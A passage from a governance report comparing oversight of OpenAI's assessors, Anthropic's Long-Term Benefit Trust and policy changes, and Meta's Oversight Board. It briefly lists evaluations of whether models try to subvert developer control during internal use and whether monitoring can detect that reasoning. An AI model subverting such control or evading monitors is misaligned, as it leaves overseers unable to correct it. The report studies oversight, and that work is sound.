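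Chen's reply doesn't settle how much access Apollo has. His word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might add more later. If so, Meinke would be wrong about the full scope but perhaps right about the first step.

OpenAI had announced that Apollo would assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
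4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

One part of one model's training could provide evidence on the first claim, but only for that part. It would provide almost none on the third, because Apollo would need records of what models did while employees were using them. For the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised access to more than one selected model, to monitoring systems and to the behaviour those systems had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI offered less than its announcement had promised. Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo and judged the access insufficient to assess the four claims.

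METR's first assessment also covers a single training run, but its question is about that run, so the narrow scope does little harm if the conclusion is equally narrow. Apollo's problem would be having to answer broad questions from little evidence, though it can list the ones it could not assess.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had already said the limited terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating on 5 December, and it is unclear whether Apollo had taken its complaint to the SSC.

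### For whom the assessors work

Transluce has published the clearest account of how the assessors, OpenAI's management and the SSC fit together.

| Decision | OpenAI's management | Safety and Security Committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the assessment | OpenAI made the agreement and approves individual staff | No publicly known role |
| What the question is | OpenAI agreed it with Transluce | No publicly known role |
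| Whether to grant more access | OpenAI decides on each request | Can hear a complaint |
| Who sees the findings | OpenAI reads the report before publication and can request redactions | Receives the complete, unredacted findings |
| How to resolve a dispute | Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then can go to executives | Can hear the dispute after that, or directly from Transluce |

The SSC has a role in the arrangement, but mostly after the work has begun. Its most valuable right is probably access to the unredacted findings. These should include results that Transluce cannot publish about internal models, and they come from people OpenAI does not pay. Transluce can also approach the committee without going through management. It is unclear whether the other three assessors must give the SSC their full findings, or whether a ruling by the committee would bind management.

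Redactions withhold more information from the public than from the SSC, but a narrow assessment scope limits what both can learn, because assessors can't report what they haven't seen.

Larkfield's committee could have this problem even with an honest auditor. Suppose the chief executive hires a firm to check whether the company's evaluation team follows its testing procedures. The firm finds that it does and gives the committee its full report. But the committee wanted to know whether the team could replace the outside testers, and whether any model had accessed a system it was not allowed to use. The committee could have asked those questions if it had hired the firm itself.

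A narrow scope can also make a skilled auditor much less useful. If the auditor catches 90% of the problems in the places it examines, but is allowed to examine only a third of the places where problems could arise, it will catch about 30% of all problems. In the worked model, an audit that weak did not help a sceptical body unless management also faced a penalty.

An assessor also has some reason to avoid offending management if management can end the relationship. Transluce, for example, takes no payment for the pilot, but it intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, on terms that OpenAI has not yet settled. Apollo's public complaint shows that assessors don't always stay quiet, and an organisation whose work depends on its credibility would lose a lot by hiding a serious finding. But after Enron, American law gave the audit committee the power to hire and pay the company's auditor,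 rather than relying on the auditor's reputation.

An auditor chosen by management also has advantages. Engineers may be more open with someone their managers invited, and may be quicker to fix what the auditor finds. Part-time directors could easily ask the wrong questions. The SSC might do best to keep the present assessors and also commission one assessment a year on a question of its own. The clause on staff and services in OpenAI's agreement with California may already give it the means to do so.

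### The White House accord and the European code

OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Mowshowitz found OpenAI's claim plausible, but noted that the company did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

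On 3 December the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards those auditors may have to apply. It is unclear whether the auditors will report to boards or to executives, and whether OpenAI's embedded assessors count as auditors.

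A company that broke these commitments would mainly risk political trouble. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of its safety researchers showed the danger of relying on companies in this way.

European rules have more legal force. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI signed the Code, but the duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025, bind developers whether or not they sign. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

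The Code requires signatories to appoint qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the most capable models. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

The Code also requires signatories to make a board committee or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing severe risks. Someone, such as the head of internal audit, must give the board or a similar body assurance that the company's risk processes work, with outside assurance where appropriate. The people with these responsibilities must have adequate staff, money and information. This requirement comes closer to what a consent body needs than the accord's deadlines do. But a company could probably still comply if its executives chose the evaluators and helped set their questions.

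## Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the outsiders who review the company's Risk Reports, whereas at OpenAI management chose the outside assessors. The board must approve changes to Anthropic's safety policy, and the LTBT can only advise on them, so the LTBT influences the policy mostly through its power to choose directors.

### Who holds which powers

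The trust has five trustees and no beneficiaries in the usual sense. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust under Delaware law, meaning its trustees run it to achieve a stated aim. At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and the number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees may receive advance notice of some board actions that could materially affect the company.

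Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

The trust's directors could therefore outvote the others if they all opposed a loosening and the trust had filled all its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (Loops, 2026) listed seven board seats, including four for the trust to fill, one of which was vacant in October. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three were Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president) and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have passed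 his own proposal even if all three trust-elected directors voted against it. It is unclear whether the tie-break rule survived the share sale.

The trust could also replace directors who approved a change it disliked. That is a serious threat, but the trustees would first need to know enough about the change to object to it. The table lists the rights of the trustees and the board under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and still appeared to be the latest version in early December.

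| Matter | Board | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change to the policy | Must approve it | Gives advice |
| Risk Report, usual case | Receives it after the executives' decision | Receives it after the executives' decision |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with other developers | Must approve it | Must approve it |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Gives advice on the reviewers | Can request a review and must approve the reviewers |
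| Briefings on training, tests and safeguards | No rule in the policy | Regular |
| Suspected breaches of the policy | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | No rule in the policy |

### A Risk Report from draft to review

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and write a draft, then ask colleagues to look for gaps and weak methods. They usually consult trusted outsiders too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report with this feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send all of this to the board and the trust.

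The internal feedback may be the most useful part of this package, because it includes criticism that management did not write. But it arrives late, because a Risk Report covers models that Anthropic has already released and some that only its employees use. The trustees are therefore often reading about risks the company is already taking.

The board and trustees also have a great deal to read. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the argument about misaligned models has eight main claims and runs to about 60 pages, including a review of the assessment by Claude. The trust's two newest members are the economist Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. Both men can follow a difficult argument, but they may not know which tests it leaves out.

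Outside reviewers could help with this. When Anthropic carries out a full external review, it must send the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. If the two executives approve a report and send it to the board and the trust on 1 March, the reviewers might not receive it until 8 March or publish their comments until 7 April, more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but the policy doesn't yet require this.

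A review can take longer in practice. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, at least nine weeks after the August report. The review was part of a larger project with access to extensive private data, so the 30-day limit may not have applied. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

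The board and the trust can veto a Risk Report only when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it. Suppose the industry's models create a 2% risk of catastrophe over a year, and a new Anthropic model would raise it to 2.1%. Anthropic could fairly say that stopping would make little difference. But if ten companies each made the same argument, together they could add a full percentage point. Requiring approval from people who own no shares in the company is a sensible precaution against this reasoning.

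The policy sets no deadline for that approval, so the trust could wait for the outside reviewers before deciding. But management controls whether the veto applies, because the executives first judge whether the risk is high. If they judge it low, they only have to notify the board and the trust. METR's agreement that the risk was low suggests that notifying them was the right procedure in August. In a closer case, the trustees might have to rely on the internal feedback to learn that some staff disagreed with the executives' judgement.

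### What version 3.0 gave up

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. This was the most important loosening in the policy's history. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned the stricter standards for future models into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

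The current version still contains some promises to delay. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if necessary to match its rivals' safety measures, when it has strong evidence that all the relevant rivals have good ones. But the company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

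Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in continuing to sell its models.

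Version 3.0 also tried to keep one benefit of the old promise. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who had helped METR devise the original idea, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal had been to make developers work urgently on reducing risk. Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap now serve this purpose. Anthropic grades itself against them, but they are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund thought the roadmap and the Risk Reports valuable, but noted that both still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

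To judge the proposal well, the directors and trustees would have needed several facts that the public text doesn't contain:

- whether Anthropic was about to reach a threshold that the old policy would have required it to stop at
- how far behind schedule its next safeguards were, if they were behind
- what a pause would have cost the company
- which safety researchers objected, and why

The public does not know what management told the directors and trustees, what the trust advised or how the directors voted. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an earlier version's rule for changing the policy, which was the same as today's. If Anthropic followed that rule, it consulted the trust and the board approved the change. The directors may have been well informed and found the argument convincing, as Williams and Freund eventually did, or they may have heard only management's case for the change.

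A summary could easily have given directors the wrong impression. Anthropic (2026) opened its public announcement by saying that the update reinforced what had worked, improved the policy where necessary and increased transparency and accountability. All of this is defensible, but a reader who stopped there would not learn that the company had dropped its central promise. The policy's introduction explains the change openly, so a director only had to read the document to learn of it, but the company's circumstances were harder to judge than the text.

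The new version also reduced what the board's approval covers. Anthropic can change its roadmap without following the procedure for changing the policy, though it shares the roadmap with the board, the trust and all full-time employees. It also says it will try not to lower goals simply because it cannot meet them. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced the goal of launching ambitious security projects, which it had met, with more detailed goals for those projects. That was probably an improvement, but management could use the same procedure to weaken a goal. The company may also depart from a safeguard described in a Risk Report if it tracks the change and discloses it, generally in a later report.

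Earlier versions contained smaller changes that would have been easy to overlook. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This may have improved the tests, but the directors lost a say in what evidence they would later receive. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model shows how valuable choosing that evidence can be to management.

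In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy amended a footnote so that the company's security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor and argued that relatively few employees could steal a model. To decide whether to agree, a director would have needed to know how many employees could steal one and what they could do with it.

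### The trust's new rights and their limits

Version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, nine weeks after version 3.0. It gave the trust the power to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. It also formally required Anthropic to give the trust regular briefings, which it may already have been doing. It isn't clear whether the trustees asked for these changes after their experience with version 3.0.

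The reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous abilities and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they cannot be related to, romantically involved with, or living with anyone there. Anthropic may hide parts of the report from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, including criticism of how the company treated them.

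This is probably the trust's best source of information outside management's control. At Larkfield, the committee could have used such a right to get an expert opinion on the chief executive's claims. But the reviewers mainly assess a document that Anthropic's staff wrote. The company expects to spend some time answering their questions, but the policy doesn't entitle them to inspect logs, code or incident records. In the audit scheme Gomez and colleagues proposed, the information these reviewers get is closer to procedural than to technical.

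The right also applies to Risk Reports, not to proposed changes to the policy. If management proposed to drop a security rule, the trustees could request a review of the security section in the latest report and use the findings in their advice. But the board would not have to wait for the review, and the section might not cover the facts that mattered most.

Anthropic must get an outside review, even if no one requests it, when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The board or the trust can decide that the redactions are serious enough to meet this condition, but the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

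Version 3.4 changed the definition of that threshold. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic now says it would not count the threshold as crossed if the overall rate of progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Its reason is that other factors might keep offsetting the acceleration. But the change could postpone a compulsory review. The trust can still request a review, so the effect may be small if the trustees realise they should ask for one.

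The same version lets Anthropic share an unredacted Risk Report with as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all employees with regular clearance received it. The others now get a version with minimal redactions. The company wanted to protect very sensitive information as it grew, which is understandable after a year of leaks and break-ins in the industry. But the policy relies on employees who see the full report to object if the public version hides too much. In a company of 4,000 people, 200 would be one in twenty, and executives might choose which employees are included.

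The policy gives the trust neither staff nor a budget. The trust agreement may provide them, but it is not public. The trustees also have other work. Bernanke, for instance, is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, according to Anthropic. Outside reviewers can do some of the work of staff, but only after a trustee notices a question worth asking. One full-time adviser who read every Risk Report and all the internal feedback could make the trust's right to request reviews much more useful.

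### Where a report of noncompliance goes

If an Anthropic engineer reports that a team skipped a required test before employees began using a new model, the board must hear about it by the next quarterly update, even if the company has not confirmed the report. But neither Anthropic's policy nor California's SB 53 requires anyone to tell the trust. The trustees might learn about the skipped test from a briefing, from internal feedback on a Risk Report or from a director they elected. Anthropic could easily fix this by sending the trust a copy of each update to the board.

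Anthropic made the process somewhat easier to use in March 2026, when it published an update that expanded the reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might break the policy. An engineer who isn't sure whether a test was compulsory can therefore find out without accusing anyone. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports, and it bars non-disparagement agreements that could stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

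About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The company's own 2024 review shows why this matters. It found that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that both posed minimal risk. An outside reviewer could catch the delay by checking dates, but would need expertise to see that a weak test may have made a model look less capable than it was.

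### The pledge on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun to receive this access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, space in its office and use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez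 Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

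METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. It thought, with considerable uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. The policy's threshold also refers to a doubling, but it concerns AI capabilities as a whole and uses a different baseline, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it. A trustee would want to see the evidence before accepting the company's view either way.

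In late November, a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the unredacted report. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

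Those reasons would not justify keeping the evidence from the trustees, who already receive confidential material. It is unclear whether the trust receives METR's full findings or approved METR for this work. The trust has the right to approve reviewers of Risk Reports, but Anthropic made the wider pledge separately.

In September 2026, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not hold the company to account. METR had too few staff, and some of them had strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR had acknowledged. Anthropic could also take away whatever authority it gave METR. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is some evidence against the concern about social ties, because an evaluator that wanted to please the company could have left it out.

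The objection about revocable access is harder to answer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators, among other things. Until such a law exists, Anthropic could reassure critics by promising not to end an evaluator's access without the trust's consent.

### Whether stockholders can override the trust

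The oldest complaint about the trust is that it may be legally too weak. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that the company had not published the details. The trust is meant to resist people with enormous sums at stake, so its founding documents could easily leave it too weak to do so, even if nobody intended that.

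Loops found no clause in the company's charter, as it stood in October, that let other stockholders override the trust. The trust's special share could not be converted into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. Any override must therefore have been in the unpublished trust agreement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the share sale documents that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The company has created a separate class of shares for non-founder employees, and these shares carry votes only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors cannot remove the trust by themselves, but the executives it oversees might be able to with their staff's help.

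Employees know more about the company's safety practices than investors do. Some might defend the trust in a dispute over a dangerous model, but many own valuable shares. At OpenAI in November 2023, most staff sided with the chief executive against a board that could not explain its reasons. Anthropic's trustees would also have difficulty explaining their reasons if they had seen only management's evidence.

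Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, although he expected it to gain control once enough founders left. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* originally listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. An economist and an astrophysicist bring other strengths, and Bernanke has made decisions in a crisis. But they will probably need more help with technical questions than a safety researcher such as Paul Christiano would.

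People at Anthropic tend to answer such doubts by pointing to the company's conduct. Amodei wrote that it had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, though it had surely made many mistakes. When Zachary Robinson left the trust, he praised the leadership's and trustees' commitment to safety in a statement on Anthropic's website. Robinson had seen more of the company than its critics had, but a departing trustee's courteous statement, published by the company, is weak evidence of what the trust could do in a serious disagreement.

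Daniela Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", referring to the company's progress. The report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic plans to publish a report every year, so the trustees have a regular opportunity to disagree in public.

They may soon have more reason to use it. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale and a concurrent private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A trust that objected to a profitable model would now also disappoint many public shareholders. A publicly reported refusal would be much better evidence of the trust's strength than praise from its former members, although a trust that got its way through private advice might never need to refuse.

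## Meta's Oversight Board, which has its own staff

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board with full-time staff, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit has no known staff for overseeing the company. The Oversight Board, which is separate from Meta's board of directors, reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. It has been taking cases since October 2020, long enough to give some idea of how much a body with staff and money but little other power can learn and prevent.

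### Money, staff and powers

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. Meta announced a first contribution of $130 million in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, according to the Oversight Board.

Board members such as Michael McConnell, a co-chair who teaches law at Stanford, have other jobs, and the staff do much of the daily work. According to the Oversight Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, users submitted about 114,000 cases in the last quarter of 2020. The staff helped to narrow these to 27, and members sent five of them to panels for a decision.

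The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. In September 2026 the board ordered Facebook to take down deepfakes of two people, a local councillor in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner, and also issued nine policy recommendations, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

The board can also write a longer policy advisory opinion, but only if Meta asks for one. Broxmeyer (2021), writing for Meta in *Oversight Board Selects First Policy Advisory Opinion Request to Review*, confirmed that this guidance isn't binding either. The board therefore has no right to be consulted on policy, whereas Anthropic has to consult its trust before changing its safety policy.

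### What Meta told the board about cross-check

Cross-check is Meta's programme of extra review for prominent accounts, meant to prevent mistaken removals. Meta usually removes an ordinary user's post at once if it appears to break the rules, but it leaves up a post from an account on the cross-check list while more reviewers look at it.

In early 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, asked the board to review its suspension of Donald Trump's accounts and to advise on how it should treat political leaders. It did not mention its cross-check programme, although the board believes many political leaders were on the programme's list. The board learned of the programme only because it asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. The company's reply was consistent with an article it had published in 2018.

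In May 2021 the board recommended that Meta explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and publish the programme's error rates. Meta said it was fully implementing the first recommendation, but the explanation it published contained no meaningful criteria. It rejected the second, saying its systems were not designed to measure the "small number of decisions" that cross-check involved.

That September The Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, which showed that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a 2019 internal review that found the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and included the admission "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly".

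The board demanded an explanation, and Meta briefed it the next day. Meta conceded that it should not have written "small number of decisions", though it said the number was small compared with its millions of daily decisions. It said cross-check reviews averaged under 10,000 a day, which could still mean more than three million a year. The phrase was defensible as a proportion, but it gave the board a badly wrong idea of the programme.

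In October 2021 the Oversight Board concluded that the team responsible for giving it information had "not been fully forthcoming". Haugen said that the company had repeatedly lied to the board. The board also acknowledged that it had never directly asked how large cross-check was. More persistent staff might have asked in the spring, but only if they had suspected that the size mattered.

### What the inquiry obtained

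A week after the briefing, Meta requested a policy advisory opinion on cross-check. The board's inquiry lasted more than a year, and Meta took months to answer some of the questions. The table shows the main results from the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022.

| Subject | What Meta supplied | What the board still lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
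| Accounts on the list | Type of account, country, language, and whether Meta considered it "civic" or a "partner" | Names |
| Delay before a decision | More than five days on average; about 12 in the United States and 17 in Afghanistan and Syria; 222 at the longest | A measure of the harm that rule-breaking posts did in the meantime |
| Accuracy | Reviewers reversed between 30% and 90% of initial findings against listed accounts, depending on the period | Evidence that Meta checked whether the final decisions were right |
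| Automatic exemptions from particular rules | They blocked about a thousand enforcement actions a day | How many accounts benefited, and what kinds |
| Penalties | The outcome of one famous case | Whether listed accounts generally got lighter penalties |

Staff can use figures like these to check Meta's claims. For example, Meta had said that the programme protected journalists in conflict zones and other vulnerable people, but 42% of the posts in the list-based review came from the United States and Canada, which had only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. The board concluded that Meta had designed the programme mainly to satisfy business concerns.

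The inquiry also tested Meta's claim, made in the September 2021 briefing, that it did not exempt any accounts from its rules. Meta later disclosed the automatic exemptions in the table, calling them "technical corrections". Each covered only one kind of violation by one account, but the board thought it was fair to call them a "whitelist".

The board sometimes got an answer by asking a specific question after a general one had failed. When it asked whether listed accounts got lighter penalties, Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data. The board was also able to ask about the footballer Neymar because the leak had named him. He had posted intimate images of another person without consent, and press reports based on the leak said that people had viewed them 56 million times before Meta removed them. Meta eventually confirmed that it had only removed the post, although the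 normal penalty was to disable the account.

The board repeatedly asked for the full list of accounts. Meta refused, saying that disclosure would violate users' privacy. The board's own legal advice was that Meta could have addressed this concern and disclosed more. After almost five months, Meta provided a version without names. The board could not tell from it whether journalists and dissidents in a given country had the same protection as the officials they criticised.

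Audit access would have solved that problem, but it would not have provided accuracy data, because Meta apparently did not collect any. Someone would have had to make Meta test for accuracy, and the board could only recommend that.

The board made 32 recommendations, including yearly reviews of the list and faster decisions. In March 2023 Meta said it would implement 11 fully and 15 partly, was still assessing one, and would take no further action on five, according to an update to Clegg (2021), *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*. Meta promised regular public reporting and a smaller backlog. The inquiry probably contributed to these changes, but Meta was also under pressure from the press, and the inquiry itself might not have happened without Haugen's documents.

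### How many questions Meta answered

The board has published counts of its questions to Meta for two sets of decisions.

| Questions | Asked | Answered in full | Answered in part | Not answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases decided by June 2021 | 156 | 130 (83%) | 12 (8%) | 14 (9%) |
| Cross-check inquiry | 74 | 58 (78%) | 11 (15%) | 5 (7%) |

These percentages would please most boards, but they give every question the same weight. The first row includes the Trump case, so it may well count Meta's uninformative reply about cross-check as a full answer. One question Meta refused to answer in that case was whether politicians or their staff had contacted it about the suspension. Both counts are several years old, so they are weak evidence of how candid Meta has been since.

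The board's questions can have an effect before it rules. By June 2021, Meta had reviewed cases the board was considering and found that it had decided 38 of them wrongly. It corrected 35 of those decisions, and users had already deleted the posts in the other three cases.

After a ruling, the staff still have to check whether Meta keeps its promises. The board asks Meta for proof of implementation. According to the Oversight Board's annual report for 2024, the board had made more than 300 recommendations since January 2021, and Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of them. That figure includes unfinished work, and a company can adopt many small recommendations while ignoring the most important ones.

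### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its hate speech rules, including those protecting immigrants and LGBTQ people. It would now act on many other kinds of rule-breaking posts only if a user complained.

Meta did not consult the board. Three days later, in NPR's *Meta Oversight Board co-chair responds to company's decision to end fact-checking* (2025), McConnell said that the new hate speech rules "came as a surprise to us". Members did get brief notice of the fact-checking decision, according to a Financial Times report summarised by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group.

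In the board's first public response, McConnell and three colleagues welcomed changes that would promote trust and free speech, and said they looked forward to learning the details from Meta (Hetzner, 2025, *Meta’s oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to relax hate speech*). Some members later told the Financial Times that the statement had not reflected their views, especially on hate speech. The board's staff could not compare the old and new rules line by line until Meta showed them the new ones.

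The board then delayed its four open cases about hate speech so that it could ask Meta a new round of questions, according to Paolo Carozza, a member who is now a co-chair, in Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. Fact-checking was harder for the board to address because it does not come up in users' appeals, and the board could not write an advisory opinion on it unless Meta asked.

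When the board issued its decisions in April 2025, it criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without saying publicly whether it had first examined their effects on human rights (Oversight Board, *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*). The board also noted there that the new policies had not affected the outcomes of the cases. It made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess the possible harm from the changes (BusinessWorld, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*). It is unclear how many Meta adopted.

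Meta did consult the board in November 2025 about the next step, expanding Community Notes to other countries. In this system, users rather than professional fact-checkers add context to posts. The board replied in March 2026 that a blanket worldwide launch could cause harm in conflict zones, in repressive states and before elections (Jahangir, 2026). By September Meta was planning to test the system in 16 South American countries, according to *Meta* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten. A regional test is closer to the board's advice than a worldwide launch would have been, but Meta may have intended to start small anyway.

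If Meta had warned the board a month before the January announcement, the staff could have asked for Meta's human rights assessment and the members could have objected in public, but the board could not have stopped the change. A body with a vote could have withheld approval until Meta produced the assessment.

### Funding and standing in 2026

The trust prevents Meta from taking back money it has already paid, but Meta still decides how much to add. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Staff were expecting more layoffs. The board had already planned to cut jobs in 2024, according to GigaLaw's *Meta Plans to Reduce Number of Staff Working on Oversight Board*.

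In May 2026 Meta committed more money to keep the board running through 2028. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta also promised to keep referring difficult cases and responding to questions. The board did not disclose the amount, so outsiders can't tell whether it makes up for the cuts. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

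The board has not become noticeably gentler. In October 2026 it criticised Meta for removing posts linked to the "No Kings" protests against Trump and to Brazil's election. Meta blamed the removals on technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). But a smaller staff can ask fewer follow-up questions, even if the board's members are just as independent. If Meta's executives can shrink the budget that pays for the whole team, they do not have to dismiss an awkward researcher. An American audit committee is better protected, because it can hire advisers and decide how much the company must pay them.

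### Staff without access or a vote

The Oversight Board could describe precisely what was missing from the cross-check list Meta owed it, but it had no vote to withhold until the information arrived. Larkfield's safety committee has the opposite weakness, because it has a vote but no full-time advisers. If it hired two, they would probably notice that the chief executive's memo left out near-misses, and would ask for the incident records. If the security team sent only a monthly count, the advisers could tell the committee exactly what was missing, and the committee could withhold its vote until it received the records.

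Staff are still useful because they gave the board time to press the same request for months and to check what Meta had done about hundreds of recommendations. A committee of part-time members would probably have given up sooner. But the most important facts about cross-check first came from a former employee, Frances Haugen. The board learned where to look from her documents, and then obtained figures on delays, regions and exemptions. This suggests that staff work best when the board also has a direct channel to employees.

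The comparison with AI safety bodies is imperfect. Anyone whose post Meta removes knows about it and has a reason to complain. Users submitted 193,137 cases in the last quarter of 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *Q4 2022 transparency report*. These submissions give the board a large supply of information that Meta's executives did not select. Users do not see what an AI model does inside the company that built it. Meta can also restore a post it removed by mistake, while an AI company may not be able to undo the harm from a dangerous model.

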